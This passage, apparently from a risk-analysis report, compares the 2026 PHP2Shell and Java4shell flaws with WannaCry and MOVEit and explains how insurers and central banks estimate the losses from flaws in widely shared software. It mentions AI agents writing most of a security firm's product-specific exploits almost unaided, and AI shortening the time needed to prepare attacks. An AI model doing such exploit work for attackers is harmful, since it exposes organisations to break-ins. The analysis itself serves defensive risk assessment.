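Each such condition reduces the share of servers open to attack. If half of an organisation's Java servers ran an affected version, 60% of those had the right processor, and 30% of the remainder decoded data from strangers, only 9% of them would be open to attack. These shares are invented, and the real ones will vary widely between organisations. As with log4j, a company may also have trouble finding out which of its products contain Java.

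The products that meet the conditions are important. Calif showed that an attacker without an account could run code on Keycloak and on Jira, Confluence and Jenkins, which companies use to plan, document and build software. An attacker with an account could also do this on several widely used data systems. Otto (2026) adds in *A vulnpocalypse bug worthy of attention* that another researcher compromised Java programs by having them connect to a malicious server, so programs that accept no incoming connections can also be at risk.

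No single exploit works against every product, so attackers must tailor an attack to each one. Calif held back the details for individual products to give users time to upgrade, but it also said AI agents had produced most of its product-specific attacks nearly on their own. If criminals can do the same, the need to tailor each attack will protect Java users less than it would have a few years ago.

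Neither CISA nor the security companies watching for attacks knew of any using Java4shell by 18 November, and Silverman (2026), in *How Java4shell Cybersecurity Bug Threatens Organizations*, found no evidence linking the flaw to that month's outages. But one day without known attacks after disclosure is weak evidence that none will follow. With PHP2Shell, the first well-documented successful attack came after three days and a serious break-in after four.

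### WannaCry and MOVEit

WannaCry was a worm that encrypted files and demanded payment. It used an exploit for Windows file sharing that the US National Security Agency had developed and an anonymous group had published in April 2017. Microsoft had released a fix on 14 March, and the worm struck on 12 May, 59 days later. It could spread without a password or any mistake by a user. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated that it affected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries within a few days.

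The victims included the Spanish telephone company Telefónica, the carmaker Renault, the German railways and Russia's interior ministry. In England, the National Audit Office found that the worm had infected 34 hospital trusts and nearly 600 general practices. Another 46 trusts were disrupted but not infected, partly because they shut systems down as a precaution, much as websites did in October 2026. Most infected machines in the health service ran a version of Windows that Microsoft still supported, but nobody had installed the fix.

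The worm could have done more harm. On the first afternoon the British researcher Marcus Hutchins registered a web address that he had found in its code. The worm was built to stop if that address answered, and most of the spread ended. (Hutchins was also one of the people who vouched for Karimi's decoy evidence in October 2026.)

Organisations use MOVEit Transfer, a Progress Software product, to send each other large files such as payrolls. On 27 May 2023, during a holiday weekend in the United States, the criminal group Clop began using a previously unknown flaw in it to steal those files. Progress published a fix on 31 May. Clop had probably stolen much of the data by then, so even an organisation that installed the fix at once could already have been robbed. The investigation firm Kroll found signs that Clop had been experimenting with the flaw since 2021.

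Only about 2,500 to 3,000 MOVEit servers were reachable from the internet, but the security company Emsisoft eventually counted more than 2,700 affected organisations and about 95 million affected people. Many of those organisations had never used MOVEit but had given their data to a payroll firm, pension service or other supplier that did. The BBC and British Airways, for example, lost staff records through the same payroll company. Schools and universities were the largest group of victims, followed by health and financial organisations.

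| Case | What was exposed | What an attack needed | When the fix came | Confirmed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, 2017 | Windows computers without a recent fix | A reachable file-sharing service, but no password | 59 days before the attack | Over 200,000 computers, in health, telecoms, transport, industry and government |
| MOVEit, 2023 | Up to about 3,000 servers | A server facing the internet, but no password | 4 days after mass theft began | More than 2,700 organisations, in education, health, finance and others |
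| PHP2Shell, 2026 | Tens of millions of services | The exact build, and several requests to the same process | 4 days after the first recorded attempt | 25 firewalls, several decoys and a few other successes by the end of October |
| Java4Shell, 2026 | An unknown share of Java servers | Certain versions, processors and uses of the decoder | On the day of disclosure | None known by 18 November |

### What separated these cases

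The clearest difference is how reliably the attacks worked. WannaCry's exploit worked on huge numbers of office computers with the same Windows code and similar settings. Clop had a single product to study and could test its exploit at leisure on its own copy. PHP is far more widespread than MOVEit, but its users run it in thousands of combinations of versions, settings and web servers, and these accidental differences made one exploit fail on most of them. The successful campaign against the firewalls supports this explanation, because a firewall maker ships the same PHP build, with the same settings, in thousands of devices. Market share alone is therefore a poor guide to how many break-ins will follow, since thousands of identical copies of a less common product may be more dangerous than millions of slightly different copies of PHP.

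Fast patching matters most when the attack is easy and a fix already exists. Slow patching was decisive in only one of the four cases, WannaCry, where a patch had been available for two months but many organisations hadn't installed it. Faster installation would have helped little against the first wave of MOVEit thefts, which happened before a patch existed. Three quarters of PHP services were still unpatched after six days, but they mostly came to no harm.

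The attackers' capabilities and aims also differed. WannaCry was a worm, so it could spread without staff to run it or choose victims. Clop avoided the labour limit on ransomware gangs by automating the theft, not locking systems, and leaving victims to get in touch if they wanted to pay. The group behind the firewall attacks could build an exploit within days but wanted only a few networks. In October, no group appeared that had both a reliable exploit and a wish to use it everywhere.

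Luck helped in 2017, when Hutchins found a way to stop the worm, and again in 2026, when PHP2Shell happened to be difficult to exploit. If a single request had been enough to attack every build, the same leak and the same speed of patching would have left tens of millions of services exposed for at least a week. Such flaws do occur, since Log4Shell was easy to exploit and nearly as widespread as PHP2Shell.

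AI could weaken two of these protections, the time needed to prepare an attack and the work of adapting it to many targets. Clop may have prepared for almost two years, while Luong had a first Java exploit in three hours. Adapting an attack to fifty builds or ten products is tedious for a person, but AI agents do this kind of repetitive work well. AI doesn't obviously help with the unpredictable traffic on a busy server, which was part of what made the PHP flaw hard to exploit. It also can't change attackers' motives, so a spy agency would still have no reason to rob thousands of clinics.

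### How insurers estimate the damage

An insurer can roughly estimate its losses from one flaw across all its clients by multiplying the number of clients by the share that use the software, the share of those still exposed when the attack comes, the share of exposed clients that attackers break into, and the average claim. Suppose it has 10,000 clients, 30% use the software, half of those are exposed, and the average claim is $400,000. The insurer would pay $30 million if attackers broke into 5% of the exposed clients (75 break-ins), and $300 million if they broke into 50%.

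Insurers can scan for the first two shares, at least for systems that face the internet. The share of exposed clients that attackers reach is much harder to predict, and the cases above suggest that it can vary widely. Attackers reached one in 760 of the firewalls with a reachable management page, and probably a large part of all exposed MOVEit servers.

*Counting the Cost*, published in 2017 by the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the modelling firm Cyence, includes a well-known scenario close to the worry of 2026. An analyst leaves a bag on a train, and inside is a report on a flaw in an operating system with 45% of the world market. Criminals buy the report, develop exploits and attack businesses for money. In the paper, the average economic loss is $9.7 billion for a large event and $28.7 billion for an extreme one. Insurers would pay $762 million of the first and $2.1 billion of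 the second, or 7% to 8%, and the victims would bear the rest.

Real events partly support the lower figure. NotPetya, a destructive worm that spread in June 2017 partly through the same leaked exploit as WannaCry, cost about $10 billion by a White House estimate. But the PHP flaws affected a larger share of websites than the scenario's 45% of operating systems, and by the end of October they had caused nothing close to such losses. The scenario also covers only one flaw. In a month with several, some losses would overlap because they would fall on the same firms, while shortages of investigators and repair staff could make each break-in more expensive.

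Insurers can try to reduce these losses as well as estimate them. Hinton reports that the insurer Coalition now warns its clients about zero-days under active attack. Insurers also commonly ask on application forms how quickly a company patches critical flaws, which is getting harder to answer honestly. Microsoft's October release alone contained 85 critical flaws, so a client that promises to fix every one within a set time could be promising more than it can do. Insurers would learn more by asking about flaws that are under attack and reachable from outside.

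### How financial authorities assess it

Central banks and supervisors care less about total losses than about whether banks can still make payments. The IMF warned in May 2026 about simultaneous attacks on widely used systems, and the ESRB's distinction between "systematic" and "systemic" risk explains why such attacks worry supervisors. Banks can still pay each other after attackers steal customer records from fifty of them, even if the losses are large. But if one flaw stops five banks from sending payments, other banks may run short of money even though nobody has attacked them.

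*Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System*, a 2020 Federal Reserve Bank of New York study by the economists Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, is the best-known attempt to measure this effect. It used records of payments between US banks to simulate a day on which one large bank can receive money but not send it, so money piles up there while other banks wait for it. In the simulation, an attack on any one of the five most active banks would seriously affect 38% of the network on average. The study also found that trouble starting at banks with less than $10 billion in assets could impair a significant part of the system, and that suppliers connect banks that otherwise have little to do with each other.

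By this standard, the October 2026 event was mild. Japanese banks chose when to take services offline and could restore them once they had installed the fix. The simulated bank can do neither, because an attacker has disabled its payment system and it has to find out what else has been changed. A flaw in shared software would produce the simulated result only if it gave attackers access to the systems that send payments, which are usually well separated from a bank's website. The IMF says the relative obscurity of specialised financial software offers some protection, but expects that protection to fade.

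### The objection that there are too few events

Critics can fairly object that such scenarios rest on very few cases. If WannaCry, NotPetya and MOVEit are the only three events of this kind in the ten years from 2017 to 2026, and such events occur at random at a steady rate, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from one every 16 years to nearly one a year. An insurer that set its premiums for the lowest rate in that range would go bankrupt if the true rate were the highest.

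The most extreme events are even harder to estimate because none has happened yet. If there has been no disaster costing $100 billion in ten years, the yearly chance of one could still be as high as 26%, since even at that rate there is a 1 in 20 chance of going ten years without one. The yearly chance could equally be one in a thousand. Ten years is too short a record to distinguish these rates, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the modeller's assumptions.

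The rate has probably not been steady either. The three events happened when specialists needed weeks or years to find a flaw and prepare an exploit. If AI greatly reduces that work, the old rate is too low for the next few years, though it may later prove too high if AI-assisted repair removes the easiest flaws from common software.

Near misses can supply some of the missing data. Even a widely shared flaw that causes little damage shows how many systems were exposed, how quickly owners patched them, and how many unpatched systems attackers entered. The PHP case produced daily counts of patched servers and attempted attacks within a week, but far less information about the break-ins themselves. Victims often keep quiet, Dream did not name the firewall maker, and CISA declined to answer questions about victims. An insurer can see its own clients' claims, but a break-in by spies may never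 lead to a claim.
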